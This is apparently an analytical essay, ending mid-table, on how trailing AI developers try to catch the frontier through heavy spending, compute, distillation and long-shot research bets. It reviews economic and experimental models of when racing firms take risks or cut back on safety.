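Meta's attempt to catch up partly succeeded. In a year and a half, while the frontier was moving quickly, Meta went from a failed release to a model within reach of the leaders, but it still trailed them on the harder tests. In August a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind in both the quality of its models and how it developed them (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*).

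### What it cost, and who else could have paid

Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta expected to spend $135–145 billion over the whole year. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Meta also moved money from its virtual-reality division to AI and announced a new class of non-voting shares, which The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) described as a way to raise more for AI. Some of the capital spending is for data centers that support Meta's apps and advertising, not frontier models.

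Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $16.8 billion (Patience, 2026), about half of Meta's capital spending. Patience's *Edition 15* also points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder and makes no money directly from the model. The return has to come mainly from Meta's apps and devices.

Advertising income also protected Meta from the immediate consequences of failure. A developer that depends on selling access to its models could lose most of its customers in a year without a competitive release. Meta gave Llama away, so it had few such customers to lose, and advertisers kept paying while it rebuilt.

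A company without those profits would have had to persuade investors to pay for a year of rebuilding after a public failure, or aim for a cheaper target. Mistral's Large 4, announced in the same week as Muse Wonder, scored 38 on the older index, 18 points below Muse Wonder Full. But Moonshot, which has no advertising business on Meta's scale, scored 46 on the new index with Kimi K3.1 Pro, two points above the standard Muse Wonder. So large profits don't seem to be necessary to reach that level, though they allowed Meta to survive a bad model and try again.

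### xAI's bet on computing power

xAI entered the race in 2023, after OpenAI and Google had built up years of experience, and tried to make up the difference with chips. It built a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. By the company's account, the first 100,000 Nvidia processors took 122 days to install and the next 100,000 took another 92. xAI then trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with what it described as ten times the compute of earlier leading models.

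Fast construction briefly brought xAI to the frontier with Grok 4, until GPT-5 overtook it, probably with far less compute. xAI seems to have got near the frontier by using more compute, while remaining less efficient than OpenAI.

The same thing happened a year later. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Claude Fable 5. By then xAI had merged with SpaceX, which was buying the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. Musk promised that the next version would beat every current model within about a month. An investor quoted by Axios doubted that either Musk or Zuckerberg had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. In late October the six highest-scoring models on the new Intelligence Index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

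### Chinese developers under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Chinese developers therefore can't copy xAI's approach even when they have the money. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip restrictions, not funding.

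DeepSeek concentrated on getting more from each chip. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, it said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of Nvidia's leading chip with slower connections, made for the Chinese market. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with the roughly 31 million Meta had reported five months earlier for its largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 outscored that model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, a widely quoted figure that leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

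By July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on some important benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* presented the contrast as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and his claim is consistent with Barry's October estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that field.

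Results on the newer tests were uneven. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. It scored 37% on a refined set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68% for the leader, and 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63%. Less compute could explain the low scores, since larger models tend to absorb more knowledge, or Moonshot may have focused on coding.

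A developer also needs chips after training, to serve its customers. Open weights reduce this problem, since American cloud companies can run a Chinese model on their own processors. In July, open-weight models from five Chinese developers took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter. The export controls have not prevented Chinese developers from following closely or from finding users. They may have prevented one from leading, but nobody can observe how Moonshot or DeepSeek would have done with as many chips as xAI.

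### Distillation

A developer can also learn directly from a rival's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The model being trained learns to reproduce the stronger model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. This is often quicker than finding a good way to solve a problem by trial and error.

Developers routinely distill their own models. Meta used Behemoth, an unreleased model with two trillion parameters, to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. The disputes are about using a competitor's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers, in their terms of service, from using outputs to build a competing model.

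OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax.

DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation during the peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged training the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. This answer covers only R1, so it doesn't settle Anthropic's later complaint about Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI base their accusations on account records that they hold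 themselves, and both have a commercial interest in the matter.

Experiments give a better idea of how much distillation can help. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek tried two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to practice problems, raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems to 47%. Training the same model on R1's outputs instead raised it to 72.6%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its distilled models, so the millions of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax would be enough to make a difference if they were suitable for training.

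Imitation worked much less well in an earlier experiment. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had barely improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The two experiments are compatible because DeepSeek started with a stronger base model and taught it one kind of skill, using worked solutions that it could check.

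Distillation therefore probably saves a capable follower time and money on particular skills, but it can't replace a strong base model and does little to help the follower take the lead. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits of AI would still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

### How leaders restrict access

Leaders can make copying harder by showing less of their models' output. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

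A developer can also keep its best model from the general public, which prevents rivals without access from distilling it. Tunguz, an investor, says access has become scarcer than money. Anthropic offers its strongest model, Mythos 5, only to approved companies through a program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. But some limits have causes other than competition. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and a Commerce Department export order cut off users outside the United States from Claude Fable 5 for about three weeks from mid-June.

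Withholding a model is expensive when models lose most of their market share within a year of release. Cutting off one customer costs less, but it does little harm to that customer if another leading developer is willing to sell. OpenAI ended Cursor's access to its models on November 12, after SpaceX bought Cursor, and cited past breaches of contract by Musk's businesses. Cursor replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic increased the amount of Claude use available to Cursor the same day.

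### What disclosure did in the disk-drive industry

Evidence from the disk drive industry partly contradicts the assumption behind all these restrictions, that a leader loses when its rivals learn from it. In *Strategic Knowledge Disclosure*, Lee (2010) studied the industry from 1987 to 1999 and measured how much leading firms disclosed by counting their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. When leaders disclosed more, trailing firms became more likely to imitate the leader's technology instead of developing a different one.

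But imitation didn't help the trailing firms catch up. Each additional unit of disclosure was associated with a 1% higher rate of next-generation launches by the leader in the following year, and a 3.4% lower rate among trailing firms. Lee attributes this to disclosure drawing rivals' attention to the leader's current technology. While they copy it, they put less effort into an alternative that might make it obsolete, and the leader gains time to develop its next product.

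If the same holds for AI, a leader that publishes its methods helps others follow but also keeps them using the approach it knows best. Secrecy and chip restrictions might then slow imitation while pushing trailing developers to look for their own methods, as DeepSeek did when it had to economize on chips.

Lee's measure has a weakness, though, because a firm that invents more will usually have more patents and launch new products sooner, even if disclosure has no effect on its rivals. Lee controlled for research spending and firm size, but neither shows how productive a firm's research was. Patents also give their owner a legal right to stop imitators, which an AI developer doesn't get by publishing a training method.

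## Taking long-shot bets

Copying the leader can bring a developer close to the frontier but rarely past it. To take the lead, a trailing developer has to find something the leader hasn't, and it may have to accept poor odds of success. Such a bet can make sense for a developer that expects to lose even if its current plan works.

### Why a worse average can be the better choice

Economists call a competitor variance-seeking if it prefers a wide spread of possible outcomes to a narrow one. Suppose the leader's next model will score 55 on some test. A trailing developer can improve its current method and score 52 for certain, or try a new method with a 20% chance of scoring 60 and an 80% chance of scoring 45. The new method has a lower average score, 48, but it is the developer's only chance of taking the lead.

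The gamble makes sense only if coming first is worth much more than coming a close second. If customers paid in proportion to a model's score, the developer would do better with the steady plan. A developer in the lead wins if nothing unusual happens, so it has no reason to take the same gamble. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* generally recommends maximizing variability from a weak position and minimizing it from a strong one, though in some contests an intermediate amount is best.

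If the new method in this example fails, investors lose money and some staff may lose their jobs. Releasing a model without proper testing is also a gamble with a wide range of outcomes, but the company keeps the gains while people outside it bear part of the loss. A developer behind the frontier has the same reason to take either gamble. The public has much less reason to object to the bet on a new method, unless it succeeds and produces a kind of AI that existing safety tests don't suit.

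### The Hail Mary pass

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which competitors can take a long shot at any time. The title refers to a long, desperate throw in American football, usually made by a team that is about to lose.

Two competitors race for a prize P. Staying in the race costs each of them c a year, and quitting is final. A competitor that stays can play safe, which moves it forward at a steady rate of 1, or take a risk, which moves it forward at an average rate of 1 + π with random swings whose size depends on σ. π can be negative, which makes the risky move slower on average than the safe one. Only the leader can win, and its chance of winning is constant, at a rate of λ a year.

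In equilibrium, a follower that stays in the race always takes the risk, however bad its average outcome. If both competitors played safe, the gap between them would never change and the leader would be certain to win. The follower would be paying c a year for nothing, so it does better to gamble or leave. It gambles while the gap is moderate and quits when the gap reaches a boundary, k*.

The leader's choice depends on how good the risky move is.

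| Average result of the risky move | Follower, until it quits | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| no better than playing safe | gambles | plays safe |
| slightly better | gambles | gambles only when the follower is close to quitting |
| much better | gambles | gambles |

Surprisingly, the leader gambles in the middle case, when the follower is about to quit. A leader usually avoids a gamble that is only slightly better on average, because it would lose more if the follower caught up than it would gain from a longer lead. But here one lucky step by the leader would force the follower out and end the contest, and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead.

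A follower in Liu's model stays in the race only because it can gamble. As the swings get smaller, the boundary shrinks towards zero, and the result approaches that of the one-stage race of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which even a tiny lead makes the follower quit.

### A worked case with equal averages

The boundary has a simple formula when the risky move is as good on average as the safe one (π = 0). The formula below follows from Liu's equations, but the numbers are only illustrative.

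Let V be the value of a competitor's position, which depends on how far ahead or behind it is, and let r be the rate at which it discounts later income. While both competitors stay in,

(r + λ)V = −c + ½σ²V″ for the follower, and

(r + λ)V = λP − c + ½σ²V″ for the leader.

The last term in each line is the effect of luck. V″ measures how the value curves as the gap changes. It is positive for the follower, which gains from randomness, and negative for the leader.

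Three conditions complete the solution. At the boundary, the follower is indifferent between staying and quitting, so both V and its slope are zero. When the leader's advantage reaches k*, its rival quits, so the leader's position is worth (λP − c)/(r + λ). The follower's and leader's values must also join smoothly where the two competitors are level. Together these give

cosh(2x) = φ cosh(x), where x = k*√(2(r + λ))/σ and φ = λP/c.

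Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, and φ measures how profitable the contest is for the leader: the expected prize per year divided by the cost per year. Since cosh(2x) = 2cosh²(x) − 1, this is a quadratic equation in cosh(x), and its positive solution gives

k* = σ/√(2(r + λ)) × arcosh((φ + √(φ² + 8))/4),

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh.

If progress is measured in years of steady work and σ = 0.25, the typical swing after a year of gambling is about three months of progress. With r = 0.05 and λ = 0.45, a leader needs a little over two years on average to win. Under these values, the follower quits when it is about 2.5 months behind if φ = 2, or 6.9 months behind if φ = 10. The same equations give its chance of eventually winning.

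| Months behind | Chance of winning, φ = 2 | Chance of winning, φ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 2 | 9% | 26% |
| 3 | quits | 18% |
| 6 | quits | 3% |
| 7 | quits | quits |

In the more profitable contest, the follower keeps going with only a 3% chance of winning because the prize is worth about 22 years of costs and it can quit as soon as its luck worsens. Doubling σ doubles both boundaries, to about 5 and 14 months, so a larger spread makes the follower more patient even though its average result is no better.

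A follower will also accept a gamble that slows it down on average. If the risky move makes 10% less progress on average than the safe one, the boundary in the φ = 10 case falls from 6.9 months to 5.6, but a follower closer than 5.6 months still gambles.

The leader also gambles only if the risky move is better than the safe one. With these numbers, forcing its rival out is its only reason to gamble when the risky move makes progress up to about 6% faster (if φ = 2) or 8.7% faster (if φ = 10). If the risky move is 5% faster, the leader starts to gamble once the follower is within about 2.7 months of quitting.

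Liu also considers a contest in which the loser gets a smaller prize. If that prize is a twentieth of the winner's and φ would otherwise be 10, the boundary moves from 6.9 months to 8.8. If it is a tenth, it covers the follower's costs, so the follower never quits. Revenue from second or third place should therefore keep AI developers in the race at larger gaps than in the winner-take-all case.

Nobody has measured φ or σ for AI, so we can't use the formula to determine whether a real developer three to six months behind should gamble or leave. Like a patent race, Liu's contest ends when somebody wins, so it fits a race for one decisive breakthrough better than it fits regular model releases.

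### Gambling without an exit

In other models the follower can't quit. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two competitors who can choose how much randomness to accept but can't change their average progress. Patient competitors play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. A competitor that is far behind loses little by falling further back, so if it can't quit, it keeps taking risks even when it is so far behind that Liu's follower would have left.

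Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both competitors gamble when neither is far ahead. One of them then quickly takes a clear lead. This could apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were nearly tied in late 2026, so a bold research program at either company needn't be a sign of weakness.

Earlier work reached similar conclusions. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a two-stage race in which the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that need the same effort on average. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one.

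*Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) describes an exception, in which the underdog may prefer a predictable contest. Players in the model choose how much risk to take and then how hard to work. When a contest is very one-sided, more risk makes the result less certain, so both sides work harder. If the favorite increases its effort by more than the underdog does, the underdog's chance of winning can fall. A trailing AI developer could face this problem if its gamble provoked a leader with far more compute into using more of it.

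### Choosing a different path

A long shot may only need to be different from the leader's project; it doesn't have to be riskier. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) studied a race in which each competitor has a fixed research budget and chooses only where to spend it.

In Cabral's example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor, and each must choose one of two ceramics to test. If they choose the same ceramic, it works for both or for neither, and the gap between them stays the same. If they choose different ones, one laboratory may succeed while the other fails. The leader would like to copy the laggard, who would like to avoid being copied.

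Suppose one ceramic has a 50% chance of working and the other 40%. If both labs choose the better one, the laggard can't gain any ground. If the laggard switches to the worse one, it has a 20% chance of gaining a step (0.4 × 0.5) and a 30% chance of losing one (0.5 × 0.6), so it can catch up but is more likely to fall further behind. In equilibrium both labs choose partly at random, but the leader favors the better ceramic and the laggard the worse one, so the gap grows on average.

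The laggard's choice is better for everyone else than for the laggard. The chance that somebody finds a superconductor is 50% if both laboratories test the better ceramic and 70% if they test different ones.

The argument also suggests why a leader might want its rivals to imitate it. This fits Lee's evidence that leading disk-drive makers gained when they disclosed more and trailing firms copied them. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leading boat protects its position by matching the other boat's moves.

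The result holds only if the leader is well ahead (or competitors' patience meets certain conditions) and the paths are almost equally promising. If one path is much better, both competitors take it. AI also has at least half a dozen serious developers, and Cabral warns that the result may not hold with more than two players, since a leader can't match the moves of several rivals at once.

### What weightlifters do when they are behind

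Companies rarely publish the odds they give their research projects, so it is hard to observe how much risk they take. Risk-taking is easier to observe in weightlifting, where athletes must declare a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight would improve an athlete's score by more, but the athlete is less likely to lift it.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters across 41,550 stages of competition at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same athlete at different ranks, which matters because better athletes tend to rank higher and lift more.

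Lifters announced weights at least 1.8 kg heavier when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. That estimate corrects for the effect of earlier lifts on a lifter's rank. Simpler estimates of the difference are 0.65–0.89 kg. On average, each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points.

The extra risk peaked at sixth place and then declined. Below 17th place, lifters took no more risk than the leader did. This resembles Liu's model, in which only a follower within reach of the leader gambles, except that lifters who are far behind return to safer weights, while followers in the model leave.

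Prizes affected the choice too. The largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth, the first rank without a medal. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival above them was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the rival below was close and the one above was far away.

At the same announced weight, an athlete was also at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely reason, since tiredness and weaker incentives didn't explain the difference.

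Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, found that bench-press competitors chose heavier weights when they had rivals just above or just below them. They were less likely to succeed when trying to overtake someone. These were amateur events without direct prize money, so rivalry alone seems to be enough to make people take risks.

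Other evidence is mixed. Studies that Kräkel cites found that fund managers who were behind and soccer teams that were losing also took more risk. But *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* looked for the same behavior among professional teams in a contest with clear incentives and didn't find it.

Unlike an athlete, a company can change its product, raise more money or leave the contest, and its managers may care more about keeping their jobs than about finishing first. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2017), one of the weightlifting researchers suggested that a drug company behind in a patent race might also try riskier projects. This is a reasonable guess, but data on weightlifters can't confirm it.

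### Most trailing AI developers imitate

Falling behind doesn't seem to make AI developers try something different. Most companies just behind the frontier aren't testing alternatives to large language models. Meta, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all tried to catch up by building their own large language models.

Cabral's model allows for this, because both competitors choose the same path when it is much better than the alternatives. A trailing developer can also match older frontier models cheaply and earn money without leading, so it has less reason to take a long shot than a football team losing in the last seconds of a game.

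The best-known bet against language models is Yann LeCun's. He left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to build world models, which are systems that learn to predict how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end.

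AMI's approach is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and many video models predict pixels. A JEPA system predicts a simplified internal description of what comes next, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

AMI's funding is less than 1% of what Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. To reach the frontier, such a company needs a method that depends less on budget, because it couldn't win by doing what Meta does with less money.

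### Desperation or disagreement

A developer might choose an unusual method because it is losing, or because it believes the method is better. One test is whether it would make the same choice if it were ahead. In Liu's terms, a desperate developer gambles even though the average result is poor, while one that honestly disagrees thinks the average result is good.

LeCun's case looks mostly like disagreement. He described the JEPA approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost three years before Llama 4. In a September 2026 talk covered in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he argued that JEPA had earlier origins. But Meta's troubles may well have influenced the timing of his departure, which came months after the company's reorganization under Alexandr Wang.

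Ilya Sutskever's move is harder to explain by desperation, because he was chief scientist at OpenAI and left in May 2024, when it was still a leader. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligent AI. In late 2025 he said the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. But the company had started behind its rivals and with less compute, so an unusual approach was also its best chance of leading.

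Louis Castricato, a computer scientist, had studied language models for more than seven years when he started to feel that the work was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). That feeling could come from doubts about the technology or from the difficulty of contributing to it outside the richest companies, and the two have different implications for whether the technology will stall.

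Companies near the frontier also fund unusual research, and those with enough money can do so without giving up a safer plan. Google DeepMind, for example, has developed a series of world models called Genie alongside Gemini, its main family of language models.

OpenAI's rise shows how a bet can look like a long shot to others but not to the developer making it. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then much smaller than Google, bet that transformer models would keep improving as they were made far larger. In 2020 it released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI had already published measurements showing that performance improved predictably with size, so it had good reason to expect a better result than many outsiders did. OpenAI is an unusually successful case,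 though, and there is no comparable record of the laboratories whose bets failed.

An overconfident founder would sincerely disagree with the leader and still be making a bad bet. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* (2025) cites evidence of overconfidence among chief executives, fund managers, and chess and poker players, who often compete in contests that reward relative performance. Publishing an idea early is good evidence that its author believed it, but doesn't do much to show that the idea is right.

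Investors may have different reasons from the founders they support. A fund that owns shares in several AI companies can back a method with a 10% chance of success if the possible return is large enough, even if it doesn't think language models will fail. The founder may be certain the method will work while the investor may be hedging, so the bet doesn't necessarily mean that either is desperate.

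The technical evidence for AMI's bet is still thin. Tech Times reported that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models brittle. Language models meanwhile kept improving, which is evidence against a general stall, but LeCun's claim is narrower and concerns understanding the physical world. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes AMI and similar companies as highly secretive about their progress. Secrecy helps a company surprise a richer rival, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the bet is working.

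## Cutting back on safety

Cutting corners on testing, safeguards or security puts other people at risk as well as the company, whereas a failed research bet mostly hurts the company that made it. But a trailing developer can sometimes do less testing without cutting corners or adding any risk, because a model that is too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon needs fewer safeguards than the leader's.

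### Why being behind might matter

The usual argument for expecting trailing developers to cut corners has three premises:

- Safety work slows a developer down.
- Time is worth more to a developer that is behind than to one that is ahead.
- Other people bear part of the harm from an unsafe model, so the developer doesn't take all of it into account.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from the tradeoff between speed and safety. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Each firm has limited resources, so whatever it spends on speed it can't spend on safety. Real developers face a similar choice, since a finished AI model earns nothing while testers are still examining it.

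But caution can also attract customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of Claude, but within days Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

The claim that others bear part of the harm is easy to defend. A court can order a company to pay damages, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the company has.

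The claim about time is the least certain. A developer that is years behind gains little by releasing a model one month earlier, while a leader that is one month ahead could lose its lead by waiting. Economic models differ on which of the two will take the extra risk.

### A small lead can make the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

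A team's payoff depends on who wins and whether the AI is safe:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The team builds a safe AI | 1 |
| Another team builds a safe AI | 1 − e |
| Any team causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower is better off undercutting the leader if

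s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, the highest it can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If its lead, Δ, is at least e, it can choose complete safety.

For example, with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's threat to undercut the leader is credible only if the follower's safety level is 0.2. The follower never wins, so its carelessness does harm only by pressuring the leader to cut safety.

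| Size of the lead | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

In this model, the danger comes from a close race. A follower that falls further behind makes the race safer, because the leader can take more precautions and still win. This result depends on the assumption that only one developer wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In 2026, however, AI developers all release models whether or not they lead, so a careless trailing developer could cause harm without winning.

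The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from a range starting at zero. For two teams, a range of 0 to 1 and an e of 0.5, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows either capability, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small reduction in safety would win it the race.

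*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that competitors compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Public benchmarks give AI developers this kind of information, so benchmarks could make a race safer or more dangerous depending on how close the developers are.

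### When a laggard gambles with safety

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about competition between states, gives the laggard a more active role. In its model, two states each want to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Their knowledge can improve from one round to the next, up to a level at which the technology is completely safe. Until then, each state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

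Payoffs are −1 for a disaster, 0 for winning and −e for losing, which is Armstrong and colleagues' scale with 1 subtracted from each payoff.

In a simplified case, nobody's knowledge improves and the leader tries a cautious version in every round. Each of the leader's attempts has a 19% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard knows less, so each of its attempts has a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster rates come from one of the paper's examples, and the other numbers are illustrative.

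| How the race ends | Laggard waits | Laggard tries too |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 5% | 30% |
| Leader wins | 95% | 47.5% |
| Laggard wins | 0% | 22.5% |

By joining in, the laggard makes a disaster six times as likely but halves its chance of losing. This is worthwhile only if its hostility to the leader, e, is above about 0.53. If the technology is weaker, so that the laggard's attempts have a 1% chance of winning and the leader's have an 11% chance, e must be above 0.91. A laggard therefore gambles if it is hostile enough to the leader and capable enough to have a real chance of winning.

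If this laggard caught up, it could use the cautious version too, and the overall risk would fall from 30% back to 5%. Helping a hostile laggard could therefore make everyone safer. But helping a laggard that would otherwise have waited could make everyone less safe, because catching up gives it a reason to start making attempts. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. Runners level with the leader have less need to cheat, and those far behind have given up.

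The paper reports a similar pattern when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, so the wish to win can be enough to lead a state to take excessive risks.

Safety research can also raise the overall risk of disaster by making states more willing to use a dangerous technology. In one example with low enmity (e = 0.3), both states use the most powerful version throughout if the chance that an attempt causes a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. An improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore persuade both states to use a version they had been avoiding.

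The level of enmity between AI companies is hard to estimate. Losing a market is much less bad than a disaster that kills people, which suggests that enmity should be low. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each have founders who started the company partly because they didn't trust an existing one with advanced AI. In the model, someone who believes that a rival's victory would be dangerous has high enmity, even without disliking the rival.

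### Matching the most reckless competitor

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by contrast, presents a model in which all competitors end up with equally strict safety restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others.

Polborn assumes that the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A more careful player can therefore loosen its restrictions to match, which improves its chance of winning without adding any risk. All players end up with equally loose restrictions. Whether they stay at that level depends on the player that most wants to win, because it has the most to gain by loosening further.

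With two players, and a risk that rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is

p = 1 / (1 + 4(1 + π/2)/(απ)).

Here π is the value of winning to the player who wants it more, relative to a loss of 1 from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. If π is 0.1, a catastrophe is at least ten times as bad for each player as winning is good. Even then, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30.

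Having no restrictions is also stable in this model. A player that tightened its restrictions alone would be more likely to lose and would face just as much danger from its rival.

The players in Polborn's model differ in what they want but not in what they can do, so none of them is ahead or behind. A trailing developer would set the safety standard for everyone only if it wanted to win the most. The result also depends on the assumption that a second careless developer adds nothing to the risk from the first. If each unsafe AI model adds some danger, a developer still reduces the total risk by staying careful.

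### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants recruited online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points.

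Unsafe also earned more in each round. It earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. But at the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum rate multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

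Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Instead, players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The test results indicate that Unsafe choices were more common in a third group, added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, although one figure caption states the opposite.

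The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This exploratory analysis is weaker evidence because a search through many possible patterns can find one by chance. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice. A positive number in the table means Unsafe was more likely.

| Factor | Leaving out the player's first-round choice | Including it |
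|---|---|---|
| Being one step further ahead | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
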